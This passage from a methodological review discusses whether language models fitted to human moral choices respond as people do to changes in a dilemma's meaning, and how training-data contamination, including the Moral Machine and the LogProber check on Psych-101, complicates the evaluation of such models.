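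These changes typically made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The effects on people were similar in size, but people responded most to family ties (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. A model that matches people's judgments in cases involving strangers may therefore not match them when relatives are involved.

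Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas doesn't necessarily shift as they do between versions, but the human sample is rather small for this comparison. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so if the four versions were equally common, about 33 people answered each one. The difference between two versions would then have a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the shifts. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do would show only a modest correlation with such noisy measurements.

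These studies suggest two requirements for a language model fitted to moral choices. Its predictions should stay roughly the same when only the format or order changes, and they should change as people's answers do when the meaning changes. Schröder and colleagues' beard example shows a failure of the second requirement that averaging over formats would not reveal.

### Test data that the model has already seen

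A second dataset is independent of a weighted-sum model if different people answered different questions. This isn't enough for a language model, because the dataset may have been in its training text, a problem researchers call contamination. Jotautaitė and colleagues give contamination as one reason for writing new dilemmas instead of using established moral surveys.

Tests on the Moral Machine are especially vulnerable to leakage from training data. Its main findings appeared in 2018, and the web text used to train a language model probably includes the finding that people prefer to spare the young. The model could reproduce that preference without having learned anything general about moral choice, even if the individual answers were not in its training text.

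Binz and colleagues checked Psych-101 with a method called LogProber, which measures how predictable a text is to the model as it continues. In a memorised text, the first few words are enough to make the rest almost certain. The method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to the words so far and fits the curve

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

where x is the position in the text. A large B means that the curve flattens early, which suggests memorisation. Binz and colleagues set the threshold at log B = 1 and found no evidence of contamination.

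This check does not rule out earlier exposure to the results used in Centaur's moral test. Binz and colleagues describe applying it to the experiments in Psych-101, which doesn't include the Moral Machine. They also used only the text up to a participant's first choice, so the check tests for exposure to the instructions, not the results. A model could have learned from newspaper articles what most people chose in the Moral Machine, even if it was never trained on Binz and colleagues' written version of the pictures.

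The most reliable precaution is to use human answers that were unpublished when the language model was trained. Keswani and colleagues' larger kidney study appeared in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, so it would be a reasonable test for a model based on Llama 3.1. New versions of old questions also work if researchers collect new human answers to them, as Schröder and colleagues did.

A language model's accuracy may fall on new questions because they are harder, so a fall alone doesn't prove contamination. A weighted sum fitted to the same training choices can serve as a control. Suppose the language model's accuracy falls from 84% on a public dataset to 75% on a new one, while the weighted sum's falls from 77% to 74%. Harder questions may account for about three points of the language model's nine-point fall. The other six could come from contamination or from a greater reliance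 on familiar wording. Rewording some of the public questions without changing their meaning would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Contamination also makes it harder to credit fine-tuning with a success. If a Llama model fine-tuned on Moral Machine answers predicts the kidney choices well, the original Llama might have predicted them just as well. Researchers should therefore test the original and Centaur too. Centaur has the same base and was trained on millions of human choices that were apparently not about moral questions. If the model fine-tuned on Moral Machine answers beats both, it has probably learned something about moral preferences that carries over to the kidney choices. If it only matches Centaur, general training to predict people's choices in experiments would explain its improvement over the original Llama.
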